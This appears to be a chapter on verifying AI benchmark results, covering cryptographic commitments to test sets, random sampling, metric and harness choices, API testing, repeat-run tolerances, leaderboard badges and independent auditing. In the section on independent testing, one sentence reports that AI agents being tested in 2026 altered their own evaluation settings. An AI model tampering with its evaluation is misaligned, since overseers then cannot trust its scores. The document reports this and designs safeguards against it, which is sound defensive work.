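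2. *Hash each item with a salt.* A salt is a long random string that the tester keeps secret for now. For item *i*, the tester computes leaf*ᵢ* = H(*i*, salt*ᵢ*, image*ᵢ*, label*ᵢ*), where H is the hash function. Including the number *i* ties the image to its place in the list.
3. *Build a Merkle tree.* The tester hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the *root*, remains. Changing one label changes its leaf, every hash above that leaf, and the root.
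4. *Publish the root and the number of items, with a time stamp,* in a place where the tester can't rewrite them. Without the number, the tester could later pretend that the test had always had 970 items.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) uses much the same construction for labelled sound recordings, but without the salts. It suggests publishing the root in an append-only log, a public record that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

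Each round roughly halves the number of hashes, so reducing 1,000 hashes to one takes ten rounds. To show that image 17 belongs to the set, the tester reveals the image, its label and its salt, plus the ten hashes needed to compute the root. The verifier hashes the item, combines the result with the first of the ten hashes, hashes again, and repeats this with the other nine. If the final result matches the published root, the item belongs to the set. The ten hashes take up 320 bytes, and a proof for a set of a million items would need only twenty hashes.

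For a set this small, the tester could publish all 1,000 leaves, which take up about 32 kilobytes. Morla and colleagues do something similar for their 36 private items, with a hash of each item and another of the whole file. The tree is more useful for very large sets, or when a zero-knowledge proof has to refer to the test set by a single short value.

Without salts, a developer who had the images but not the labels could try both labels for each image, as with the single label earlier. This would reveal all 1,000 labels with about 2,000 hashes, which a laptop could compute in a few minutes at most. Publishing only the root doesn't fully solve this, because opening image 17 also reveals the leaf of the image next to it. Each item needs its own salt, because if all items shared one, opening a single item would expose the rest.

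An auditor can use the root to check for changes while most of the items stay secret. Suppose the run used altered versions of 30 of the 1,000 items. If the auditor picks 100 items at random and checks the versions used in the run against the root, the chance of finding at least one altered item is 96%.

### Committing to the model before drawing the items

The root prevents the tester from editing the test items unnoticed, but a developer who knows the items can still build a model to fit them. *Commit-then-challenge* prevents this by requiring the developer to commit to the model before anyone draws or reveals the items.

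*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version for a buyer and a seller. The seller publishes a hash of the weights, and the buyer publishes a hash of the test set. Both deposit money, which they can lose by cheating or pulling out. The buyer sends the test items only after these steps, and the seller returns the model's outputs with a proof that the committed weights produced them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order for language models. But this order is easy to overlook. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes for proving properties of a model and found six at least partly vulnerable to attacks like their own. Several of the schemes did not specify when the developer sees the test data, or allowed public test sets.

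If the model is fixed before the test images are drawn, the ordinary mathematics of sampling applies even when the developer is dishonest. Suppose the hospital wants an error rate of at most 6%. The auditor draws *n* fresh images and passes any model whose measured error is at most 6% plus a margin δ. Luck and colleagues show that a model with a true error of 6% or less then fails with probability at most 2e^(−2*n*δ²), and that a model with a true error above 6% + 2δ passes with at most the same probability. With 10,000 images and a margin of two points, both probabilities are below 0.1%, so a model that passes almost certainly has a true error of no more than 10%. With only 1,000 images, the same certainty requires a margin of about six points, and a pass rules out only errors above roughly 18%. It therefore does not rule out a program that always answers "negative", which has an error of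 10%. The formula is cautious, and exact binomial calculations give tighter limits, but 1,000 images are few for a test with money at stake.

Someone still has to choose the items. A tester who favours the developer could pick easy ones, and one who favours a rival could pick hard ones. Public randomness takes the choice away from both. Suppose the tester has committed to a pool of 5,000 labelled X-rays and the developer has committed to the weights. They agree that a public random number *R*, due to appear at noon tomorrow, will decide which 1,000 images to use. After noon, anyone can compute

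seed = H(root of the pool, commitment to the model, *R*)

and then hash the seed together with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Dividing each result by 5,000 leaves a remainder between 0 and 4,999, which picks out one image. Repeats don't count, and the draw stops at 1,000 images. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) traces this kind of seed to the beacon project of NIST, the US standards institute, and notes that the cryptographer Ronald Rivest suggested the beacon as an alternative to dice for choosing which ballots to check in election audits.

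A *randomness beacon* is a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a prototype that posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value carries a signature, a time stamp and the hash of the previous value, so even NIST could not change an old value unnoticed. An operator could still know a value before it appears. To guard against this, users can combine several beacons, which NIST's published reference for beacons allows. Another beacon, run by NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder, takes its numbers from a quantum experiment. *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage* (2025) describes its design, which has a certified bound on how far the bits can depart from perfect randomness.

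Other proposals take random numbers from sources that exist for another purpose. *SciCheck* (2026), which checks whether a training run took place, uses the hash of the next block on a blockchain. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) suggests using lottery results, on the grounds that anyone who could control them would have a more profitable use for that ability.

Whatever its source, *R* must become known only after both commitments are made. A developer who knows *R* before committing can recompute the commitment with new random strings until the draw suits the model. A party who dislikes the draw could also cancel the test and start again, so there should be a public record of every test that begins.

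Once the developer has received the 1,000 images, it could train its next model on them, so they are no longer suitable for testing that model. Luck and colleagues think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it reuses test items that the developer has largely learned. The pool of 5,000 images is therefore enough for five tests. The 1,000 images remain valid for the model that the developer had already committed to, and other people can use them to recheck its score or compute another metric.

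A test set can also lose its value without anyone training on it. *Where Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve* (2026), a study of models that locate objects in pictures, withdrew its claim that its test set was held out. The 2,000 examples came from a file of test results that the researchers had already scored, and their analysis of the full test set had influenced later design choices. The study recommends an access ledger that records who used which data and why, whether they could see the labels, and which decisions the data influenced.

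### Checking the labels, the mix of cases and who has seen them

None of these steps corrects wrong labels, which can be common. Nusrat cites a physician-supervised audit that flagged 27.3% of the test items in a benchmark of clinical calculations as probably mislabelled. If all of those labels were wrong, a model that answered every item correctly would score about 73%.

The usual way to check labels is to get a second opinion. Morla and colleagues asked one practitioner in each of three fields to review their 48 public cases, and the practitioners agreed with 40 of the difficulty labels. Agreement was lowest in medical triage, at 67%. The clinician rejected three labels there because triage decides how soon to see patients, not whether to turn them away. Relabelling those cases would not have fixed the problem, because the question itself was at fault.

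A second program is a weaker check on test answers if it shares the first program's assumptions. Nusrat compared the answers to 60,000 generated items with those of a second program, and they agreed almost perfectly, but both programs followed the same written specification. A reading of the official report on radiation shielding, done only after the test runs, showed that some items misstated one of its rules and left another point open. The four best models together had nine answers marked wrong, four of which followed the report. Nusrat kept the original grading and published the effect of the two problems separately. If Nusrat had changed the grading without saying so, outsiders could not have distinguished the correction from tampering.

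For the X-rays, a second radiologist could reread a random sample. If the radiologist finds no wrong labels in 100 of the 1,000 images, the whole set could still contain as many as 28, at 95% confidence. That is nearly as many as the 30 altered labels that raised accuracy to 97.0%. How the auditor picks the sample also matters. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* describes an earlier system, TRUCE, in which the auditor draws the items privately, so outsiders can't confirm that the draw was random. The paper's own system, NoCherry, uses a beacon to choose which items the tester must reveal. If only the auditor sees the revealed items, they can still be used in a later test.

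The hospital also needs to know whether the test images resemble those of its own patients. The tester can publish details of the set without revealing any image, such as the share of diseased patients, the patients' ages and the types of X-ray machine, so that the hospital can compare them with its own figures. Galtier and Marini (2019) describe *Substra*, a system for training and testing models on data that stay with their owners. They suggest that regulators and hospitals register test sets for particular diseases and that independent organisations certify them. Developers would then no longer choose their own tester, though a certified set can still differ from a particular hospital's patients.

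A time stamp shows that the test set existed by a certain date, but not who had seen it. The best evidence that a model never trained on an image is that the image didn't exist when the developer committed to the model. The tester could still lie about the date of an X-ray. Kang and colleagues propose checking documents from a trusted source for that source's signature, which an official body could add when it creates the document. A hospital's image archive could likewise sign and date each X-ray on arrival. For older images, the hospital has only the tester's access records and the contamination checks described earlier.

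After retiring a test set, the tester can release the images, labels and salts. Anyone can then recompute the root, reread the images and search public collections for copies. These checks may come too late for a hospital that has already bought the classifier, but a tester who expects them has good reason to be careful. If privacy rules forbid releasing patients' X-rays, the hospital has to rely on the auditor.

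## Fixing the model version, the settings and the metric

Even if nobody can alter the 1,000 test images or their labels, a developer can still choose how to turn the classifier's outputs into a score. Those outputs yield at least four figures that people call "F1", ranging from 0.727 to 0.94.

### Four F1 scores from one confusion matrix

The F1 of 0.727 treats "disease present" as the class of interest. The classifier output "negative" for 880 images, 860 of them healthy, and there were 900 healthy images in all, so the F1 for the healthy class is 2 × 860 / (880 + 900) = 0.966.

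*Macro F1* is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores: (0.727 + 0.966) / 2 = 0.847. It gives the 100 diseased images as much weight as the 900 healthy ones.

*Micro F1* pools the outputs of all classes before computing precision and recall. The classifier got 940 of its 1,000 predictions right, so pooled precision is 0.94. It also matched 940 of the 1,000 true labels, so pooled recall is 0.94, and so is micro F1, their harmonic mean. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) shows that micro F1 equals accuracy when each item has exactly one label. The program that always outputs "negative" has a micro F1 of 0.90, a macro F1 of 0.47 and a positive-class F1 of 0.

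Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name "macro F1". The first averages the classes' F1 scores. The second averages the classes' precision (0.822) and recall (0.878) and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages, which gives 0.849 here. The difference between the formulas is tiny in this example but can approach 0.5. If a test set has one diseased patient and 999 healthy ones, and a classifier outputs "positive" for everyone except one healthy patient, the first formula gives 0.002 and the second gives 0.50. The choice of formula can also change which of two classifiers ranks higher. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) lists several published papers that use the second formula, so a reader can't safely assume the first.

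If an X-ray can show several diseases at once, F1 can also be calculated per instance. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) describes this version, which is computed for each item and then averaged over all items. A specification should include the formula or the scoring code, because the name of the metric isn't enough to identify the calculation.

### Thresholds and unreadable answers

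The score also depends on the threshold above which the classifier outputs "positive". Suppose the developer tried two other thresholds on the same images:

| Threshold | True positives | False positives | Recall | Accuracy | F1 (positive class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 65 | 10 | 65% | 95.5% | 0.743 |
| As listed | 80 | 40 | 80% | 94.0% | 0.727 |
| Lower | 90 | 90 | 90% | 90.0% | 0.643 |

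Accuracy and F1 are both higher at the higher threshold, which misses 35 of the 100 diseased patients. F1 equals 2TP divided by the number of alarms plus the number of diseased patients. If a lower threshold adds *n* alarms, of which *a* are right, the numerator grows by 2*a* and the denominator by *n*, so F1 rises only if *a*/*n* is more than half the current F1. Going from the higher threshold to the listed one adds 45 alarms, of which 15 (33%) are right. This is less than half of the current F1 of 0.743 (37%), so F1 falls. Yet a hospital might accept two false alarms for each extra patient found. The developer should choose the threshold for the intended use, using images outside the test set, and record it before the test.

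Language models reply in text, so the tester must also decide how to score replies that give no diagnosis. Suppose a language model examines the 1,000 X-rays and gets 900 right and 50 wrong. For the other 50, 45 of them from healthy patients, it only recommends seeing a radiologist. If these replies count as errors, accuracy is 90.0%. If the tester excludes them, accuracy is 900 / 950 = 94.7%, but this method also raises the score of a model that avoids hard cases. If the scoring program counts every reply without the word "positive" as "negative", the model gets credit for the 45 healthy patients and accuracy is 94.5%.

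The nonprofit ARC Prize publishes a *Leaderboard* that ranks models on a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI. It marks a task as incorrect if the model fails to produce the full output. The newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzle games, and the software that runs it has to extract a move from each reply. ARC Prize accepts free text that contains the name of an available action, or a structured reply with exactly one action. Under a stricter rule, some of the same replies could count as failures.

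### What an evaluation specification contains

An *evaluation specification* is the full written description of a test. The table shows one for ChestReader, an invented language model that writes a short report on each of the 1,000 X-rays.

| Field | Sample entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | chestreader-2026-09-14, through the developer's API, plus a commitment to the weights | An undated name may refer to a different model next month |
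| Numerical precision | 16-bit | Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits saves memory but changes some outputs |
| Prompt | Full text in a separate file, identified by its hash | Different wording can produce different answers |
| Examples in the prompt | Four training images with their diagnoses, in a fixed order | Examples show the model what kind of answer to give |
| Tools | None, and no web search | A search might find the answers |
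| Test software | Version 2.3, identified by the hash of its code | It controls memory, time limits and retries |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, no more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per report | Temperature sets how random the output is |
| Attempts | One per image, with up to three resends after a network failure | Extra attempts raise the score |
| Compute budget | Reasoning level "high", no more than 20,000 tokens and two minutes per image | Many models do better with more reasoning |
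| Grader | sorter-2026-08-01, a language model that sorts reports into positive, negative and unreadable, plus its prompt's hash | Another grader may sort the same report differently |
| Metric | Positive-class F1, counting an unreadable report as a false negative or false positive | See the four F1 scores above |
| Test set | Merkle root and number of items | Reveals later edits |
| Runs | Five, all published | Prevents selection of the best one |

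The "attempts" field can change the score substantially. Suppose ChestReader always classifies 880 images correctly, always gets 20 wrong, and has a 60% chance of being right on each of the other 100. With one attempt per image, its expected accuracy is 94%. If the tester allows three attempts and counts an image as correct when any of them is right, the chance of success on each uncertain image rises to 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%, and the expected score rises to 97.4%. The hospital wouldn't get that accuracy in practice, because it wouldn't know which of three conflicting reports to believe. Allowing several attempts makes more sense for programming tasks if the user has tests that can identify a working answer.

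The test software, often called a *harness*, has even more influence when the model is an *agent*, which acts over many steps. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) lists what the harness controls, including the instructions, the tools, the shortening of long histories, the time limits and the treatment of technical failures.

The tester can commit to all these choices with one hash. The specification is a text file in a canonical format, with hashes in place of long parts such as the prompt and the code. The tester hashes this file, publishes the hash before the run and includes it in every result log. Anyone can then detect a later change to the settings, the prompt or the code. If the settings must stay secret until after the test, the tester adds a salt before hashing, as with the test items.

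This hash fixes the text of the specification but doesn't show that anyone followed it. For a model behind an API, the hash may fix little more than a name that the provider controls. The sample specification therefore includes a commitment to the weights. The tester still needs other evidence that those weights produced the replies.

Published scores rarely come with this much detail. Hugging Face has an optional free-text field for notes on the set-up, such as "no-tools", although a benchmark's own eval.yaml file can hold more of the configuration. ARC Prize provides more detail by publishing its test code and a configuration file for each model with the reasoning levels and token limits. It allows no additional tools unless that file lists them. Its compute budget is less clear, because the testing policy caps a run at $10,000 but the published costs for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra range from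 $17,332 to $49,791.

### How much the set-up can change a score

The clearest evidence that settings affect scores comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules. The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. In ARC Prize's original set-up, the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

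ARC Prize now reports results for two set-ups. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it has selected. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that each provider designed for its own models.

| Model | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
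| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and is presumably an adapter score, since it is far above the model's standard score. The other figures are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard set-up but trails it by two with the adapters. The same column of the results page also lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6, but that is a standard score and isn't comparable with GPT-6.2's 100%, which comes from a different test.

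The effect of one setting can also depend on another. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on its reasoning level. With the adapter, all six levels scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. A tester therefore can't measure the effect of the reasoning level on one set-up and assume it will be the same on others.

The set-up should not get all the credit for GPT-6 Astra's best score of 99.9%, as it does in the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and summaries, but scored only 38.3%. Although the two models played partly different games, a gap that large suggests that the newer model is also much better.

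Comparisons of coding agents have the same problem. Marie examined the announcements of four models in early September 2026. The reported scores on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, were 67.4% for Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. The developers had tested their models under partly undisclosed and sometimes different conditions, so these scores are not a reliable ranking. Google and Meta copied their competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard.

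Reported results for the same model also differ between developers on two other agent benchmarks. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Meta's scores are roughly twice as high, though both developers place Opus 5 ahead. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reported 75.4% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 68.3%. Google's table also lists 75.4%, but Google copied that figure from Anthropic, so it isn't independent confirmation. Marie considers it acceptable to quote a published result if the protocol is the same, but objects when a developer tunes the set-up for its own new model and uses older or lower-effort results for its rivals.

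For some scores, outsiders can't check whether the set-ups match. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, which reported 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark without disclosing the benchmark's contents or how OpenAI had vetted them.

### Rating a model or a service

In July 2026, OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which set-up gives the proper score. OpenAI argued that it had trained its models to keep their reasoning and that its own products run them this way. If so, a test that discards the reasoning measures a configuration that few customers use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. They also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older kind of interface that lacked some features.

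ARC Prize later added that it uses its standard set-up because a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only a minimal interface. The tester can also read the notes that a model keeps in this set-up. With the adapter for OpenAI's models, the retained reasoning stays hidden, so the tester knows less about how the model reached its answers.

However, an identical interface may not be neutral. The adapter adds 48 points for Gemini 4 Argon and about 16 for Fable 5.2. The standard set-up may put some models at an unfair disadvantage, or those models may depend more on their provider's software; it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone. ARC Prize publishes both scores, clearly labelled, which lets buyers choose the one that fits their intended use. A hospital that will use ChestReader through its developer's API needs the score of that service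 with the settings it will get, while one that plans to run the weights in its own software learns more from a test with a minimal interface.

### Testing through an API

A tester who has a model's weights knows which file they ran, but a tester who uses an API sees only the answers, and the provider decides how to produce them. The provider might route easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large one, or fall back on another model when the requested one is overloaded or a safety filter blocks a request. It could also ask several models and return the most common answer. Customers may benefit from all of this, but the score then measures a mixture of models, not just the one requested.

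Suppose ChestReader gets 94% of images right, but a fifth of the requests go to a fallback model that gets 84% right. The expected score is then 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 84% = 92%. If use of the fallback depends on how busy the servers are, the same test could give 94% at night and 92% at noon, even though every setting in the specification is the same.

The tester can ask for a dated version with routing and fallback switched off, or at least for a label on each reply that names the model behind it. The specification should also state how the tester will handle replies from other models. When testing the model, the tester should discard these replies and send the requests again, but when testing the service, the tester should keep them, because customers would receive them too. The tester still has to trust the provider to label replies correctly. Repeating a fixed set of questions during the test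 can reveal a large change but will probably miss a small one.

A provider that recognises the tester's account could also give it a better model than customers get, or swap the model after the test. Testing through an ordinary customer account makes it harder to give the tester a better model. For models with public weights, the specification should name the hosting company, since two hosts may run the same weights at different precision. ARC Prize uses another public provider if an open model's creator offers no API.

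Technical failures can affect which scores appear. ARC Prize sometimes can't complete a test because requests keep timing out, especially at high reasoning levels. It promises to explain any level it leaves out for this reason.

### Setting a tolerance for a repeat run

A verifier who repeats a test exactly may still get a different score. At temperatures above zero, a language model chooses its words partly at random. Even at temperature zero, its answers can vary because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference in a total can change one word, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Agents vary more, because one different action can change what they see afterwards.

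The X-ray classifier should give nearly identical results each time it is run. Only images whose output is almost exactly at the threshold can be classified differently, and the tester can list them in advance. If there are three such images and a repeat run classifies 30 images differently, the difference needs another explanation.

For a language model, the tolerance should reflect how much its answers vary on the same items. The standard error from the earlier section answers a different question, namely how much the score would vary with new images. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that the model gets item *i* right. If the items vary independently, the number of right answers in one run has variance Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), and the difference between two runs has twice that variance. The expected number of items that are right in one run and wrong in the other is also Σ 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). A tester can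 therefore run the test twice, count the items *d* whose result changed, and use √*d* as the typical difference between two runs:

tolerance ≈ 1.96 × √*d* items, at 95% confidence

ChestReader has 100 uncertain images, each with a 60% chance of success, so about 2 × 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 results will change between two runs. The tolerance is 1.96 × √48, or about 14 images, which is 1.4 percentage points. The formula for new images would have allowed a difference of 2.1 points and let more false claims pass. If the developer reports the average of five runs and the verifier does one, the tolerance falls to about 1.1 points.

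The tester should put the tolerance in the specification before the repeat run, so that nobody can widen it to fit the result. A score can fall outside the range without any fraud. This happens by chance in five of every hundred honest repeats, and a changed API or a busy server makes many items vary together, which the formula doesn't allow for. Some cheating can also go undetected because the score stays inside the range. A developer who runs ChestReader five times and reports only the best run gains about 0.6 points on average, which is too little for a single repeat to reveal.

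ARC Prize reports a single run. GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the standard set-up with no reasoning and 17.5% with low reasoning. Without repeat runs, a reader can't tell how much of that difference is due to chance. ARC Prize also limits how far a submitted system's scores on public and semi-private tasks may differ, to between 3 and 15 points depending on the test. These limits help detect systems fitted to the public tasks, but they compare scores on different tasks, so they can't be used as a tolerance for repeat runs of the same test.

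## Having an independent party run the test

A tolerance for differences between runs is useful only if somebody repeats the test. The simplest way to check a doubtful score is to have someone with no stake in it run the test. How much that person can establish depends on what the developer provides.

### From uploaded answers to a visit on site

| The developer provides | The outside party sees | The developer could still | The outside party could still |
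|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs for the test images | 1,000 outputs | Produce them without the model | Use wrong labels or publish a false score |
| The model itself | The weights and the outputs | Sell a different model | Copy the weights, change the settings or publish a false score |
| An API | Replies to its requests | Answer with a different model and keep the questions | Alter or omit replies |
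| Access on its premises | The files and machines it is shown | Prepare a machine for the visit | Leak secrets or misreport what it saw |

The least demanding arrangement is a server that keeps the labels secret. The developer downloads the 1,000 X-rays, runs the classifier on its own machines and uploads the outputs, which the server compares with the labels. The developer doesn't have to share the weights, but the server can't verify that the classifier produced the outputs. A radiologist who spent a minute on each image could label the whole set in about 17 hours, and the developer could upload those labels as the classifier's outputs.

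The labels also have to be secret. BenchHub, a platform with 95 leaderboards, scores uploaded predictions on datasets such as ESC-50, a collection of short sound recordings. Anyone can download ESC-50's labels, so in principle a developer could upload them as predictions and get a perfect score without a model.

VIDRAFT (2026), a Korean AI startup, withholds the labels in LEADBOARD, a set of rankings for models that predict the properties of drugs. At its launch in August 2026, LEADBOARD covered 18,382 compounds with secret labels. VIDRAFT's own trial shows how much whoever holds the labels can influence a score before anyone uploads anything. It tested one model on one dataset and measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The score differed by 0.211 depending only on whether VIDRAFT had divided the data by date or at random. That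 is a very large difference on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

If the developer submits the model itself, the platform runs it and the developer never sees the test images. The platform should disconnect the machine running the model from the internet, because the developer's software could otherwise send the images out. In 2026, AI agents being tested altered the settings of their own evaluations, so the grading program and the labels should be on a separate machine that the tested system can't reach. The platform can also publish a hash of the weights it ran. If it later releases the images, the developer can rerun the model and dispute a false score.

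Testing through an API keeps the weights private but lets the developer see the questions and choose which model answers them. It also makes the platform easier to check, since both sides can store every request and reply. If their records differ, a third party can't tell which is genuine unless the developer's server signs each reply. Signatures stop the platform from altering replies, and numbering the requests makes it harder to leave out inconvenient ones.

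An auditor on the developer's premises can inspect things that an API doesn't reveal, such as the weights file, the training records and the software that routes customers' requests. The auditor can compare hashes to check that the weights used in the test match those in the live service. However, the developer owns the machines and could rig the hashing program to print the expected value. The auditor could bring a computer and load the weights onto it, but then the developer has to trust the auditor not to leave with them. If the test runs on the developer's computer, the developer can copy the test images. Protected hardware, which Google DeepMind and the auditing institute AVERI have tried in a pilot, is meant to keep both the weights and the test images secret.

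### Hugging Face's Community Evals

Many leaderboards ask for less than any of these arrangements. Hugging Face's Community Evals, introduced earlier, accepts a bare number, though it also offers a way to earn more trust. A score reaches a leaderboard in three steps:

1. The owner of a test set uploads it to the Hub with a file called eval.yaml, which describes the task and how to run it. The file uses the format of Inspect AI, an open-source program for testing models.
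2. The Hub checks that the file is valid, and Hugging Face decides whether to add the test set to its list of official benchmarks.
3. The developer puts a results file in the model's .eval_results folder, or an outsider proposes one through a *pull request*, a suggested change that other users can see and discuss. The Hub ranks both kinds of score together.

The word "official" therefore describes the benchmark, not the scores. Hugging Face promised an initial list of four benchmarks in its launch announcement, *Community Evals* (2026). A later page by OpenEvals, *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026*, covers 11, and there were 49 by October.

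Each score can carry badges. The conditions in the table come from the documentation by Hugging Face.

| Badge | Condition | What a buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| verified | The results file contains a valid token from a run with Inspect AI on HF Jobs, Hugging Face's computing service | The test program ran on a machine that the developer doesn't own |
| community | Someone proposed the score in a pull request that is still open | An outsider may have run the test, or may have copied the number from a paper |
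| leaderboard | The score links to the benchmark | Where to find the rival scores |
| source | The score links to logs or an outside page | Where to look for evidence |

The token, called verifyToken, is cryptographic evidence that Hugging Face can check. Hugging Face had used such tokens before. *Add verifyToken field to verify evaluation results*, from Hugging Face's automatic evaluator, proposes adding one to a model's existing results so that they stay "verified" on an earlier leaderboard.

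Hugging Face describes the badge in stronger terms than the condition supports. The launch announcement says verified badges prove that results can be reproduced, and Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* says the "verified" field shows whether a result "has been independently verified". The condition requires only one run on Hugging Face's machines. The developer can start that run, and so could start five runs and publish only the best result. If the test program queries a model through an API, the replies still come from a machine that the developer controls. The badge also doesn't show that the model is free of contamination. Hugging Face concedes that the system won't stop anyone from training on test sets, and aims instead to show who evaluated what, how and when.

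Developers also keep some control over what outsiders report. InfoQ notes that they can close other people's pull requests and hide results on their own models' pages. A hospital that sees one flattering score can't rule out that someone else obtained a lower one.

So far the badge has made little difference, because hardly anyone seems to use it. VIDRAFT counted the entries on October 22, 2026, as Blanco (2026) reports in *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face*. There were 1,108 entries from 102 organisations, covering 44 of the 49 official benchmarks. None of the entries was verified, including the 44 in first place.

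VIDRAFT has a conflict of interest because it competes on these leaderboards. Its models held 11 of the 44 first places at the time of the count, and its website now advertises 16 (VIDRAFT, 2026). The website describes the count as a self-audit, not third-party verification. There is still little reason to doubt the count of zero, because it covers VIDRAFT's own 11 first places and anyone can repeat it using the "verified" field that the Hub's public interface returns for every entry. Another of VIDRAFT's results deserves more caution because it favours the company. All 11 of its leading entries had notes on how the test was run, compared with 17 of the 33 from other organisations. These notes are only the developers' own descriptions, and the interface does not show who ran a test.

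An unverified score may well be correct. But as long as unverified scores rank alongside verified ones, a developer has little reason to pay for a run on Hugging Face's machines, especially for a very large model.

Several of VIDRAFT's leads would be weak evidence of a better model even with a badge. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions, its model scored 88.12% and the best rival 88.00%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.30 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √(0.30² + 0.30²) = 0.42 points, more than three times the lead. On the mathematics test AIME 2026, VIDRAFT's model scored 100%, 2.3 points ahead of the next organisation's. That score counts the most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem. Single attempts averaged 98.75%, so the lead shrinks to about one point if the rival reported single attempts. Running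 the same test on a trusted machine would reproduce these figures but would not make them more comparable.

### Spot checks

An outside party doesn't have to repeat the whole test. Suppose the developer publishes the X-ray classifier's output for every image, and a share *f* of these outputs is false, meaning that the committed weights don't produce them. An auditor who reruns one random image misses the fraud with probability 1 − *f*. For independent picks these probabilities multiply, so *k* reruns all miss it with probability

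(1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of the outputs are false and the auditor reruns 300 chosen at random, the probability of missing every false output is 0.99^300 = 0.049, or about 5%. That calculation allows the auditor to pick the same image twice. If the auditor picks 300 different images out of 1,000, the probability falls to about 3%.

As a rule of thumb, if a fraction *f* of the outputs is falsified, rerunning 3/*f* randomly chosen inputs leaves about a 5% chance of missing the fraud. This number doesn't depend on the size of the test set, so 300 reruns are enough to check for 1% falsification even among a million images. Larger frauds take fewer reruns to catch. To turn a genuine 91% into 94% on a test with 1,000 outputs, a developer has to falsify at least 30 of them, and 100 reruns will probably reveal that.

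Fewer reruns may be enough if the developer has paid a deposit and loses it when caught cheating. With 30 reruns, the auditor catches a 1% fraud only about one time in four, but cheating stops being profitable once the deposit is about three times the possible gain.

The developer must commit to all the outputs before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise the developer could run the model honestly on the chosen images and invent the rest. The auditor also needs access to the committed weights, because a developer that reruns the chosen images on its own machines could repeat the false outputs.

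Language models make spot checks harder because their outputs can change between runs even without fraud. ChestReader, the invented language model from the previous section, gives a different result on about 48 of the 1,000 images when the test is repeated. An auditor who reruns 300 images should expect about 14 mismatches without any fraud, give or take four. If 1% of the published outputs were false, the auditor would see about three more mismatches, too few to distinguish from chance. The auditor can reduce this problem by fixing the random choices in the specification, or by rerunning each image many times to see whether the published output is plausible.

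A platform could use the same method on whole leaderboard entries. If 5% of the 1,108 entries on Hugging Face were false, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Hugging Face could rerun those 60 on its own machines if it had the weights and the entries described their settings well enough.

A spot check finds outputs that the model didn't produce. It can't detect contamination or reveal runs that the developer never published, such as those from private testing on Chatbot Arena.

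### Who pays the evaluator and who sees the answers

An outside evaluator may have its own stake in the results. If a developer pays for the test, the evaluator may want to keep that developer as a customer. If the evaluator shares test items with one developer, that developer has an advantage over its rivals even if nobody falsifies a result.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems created by the research organisation Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

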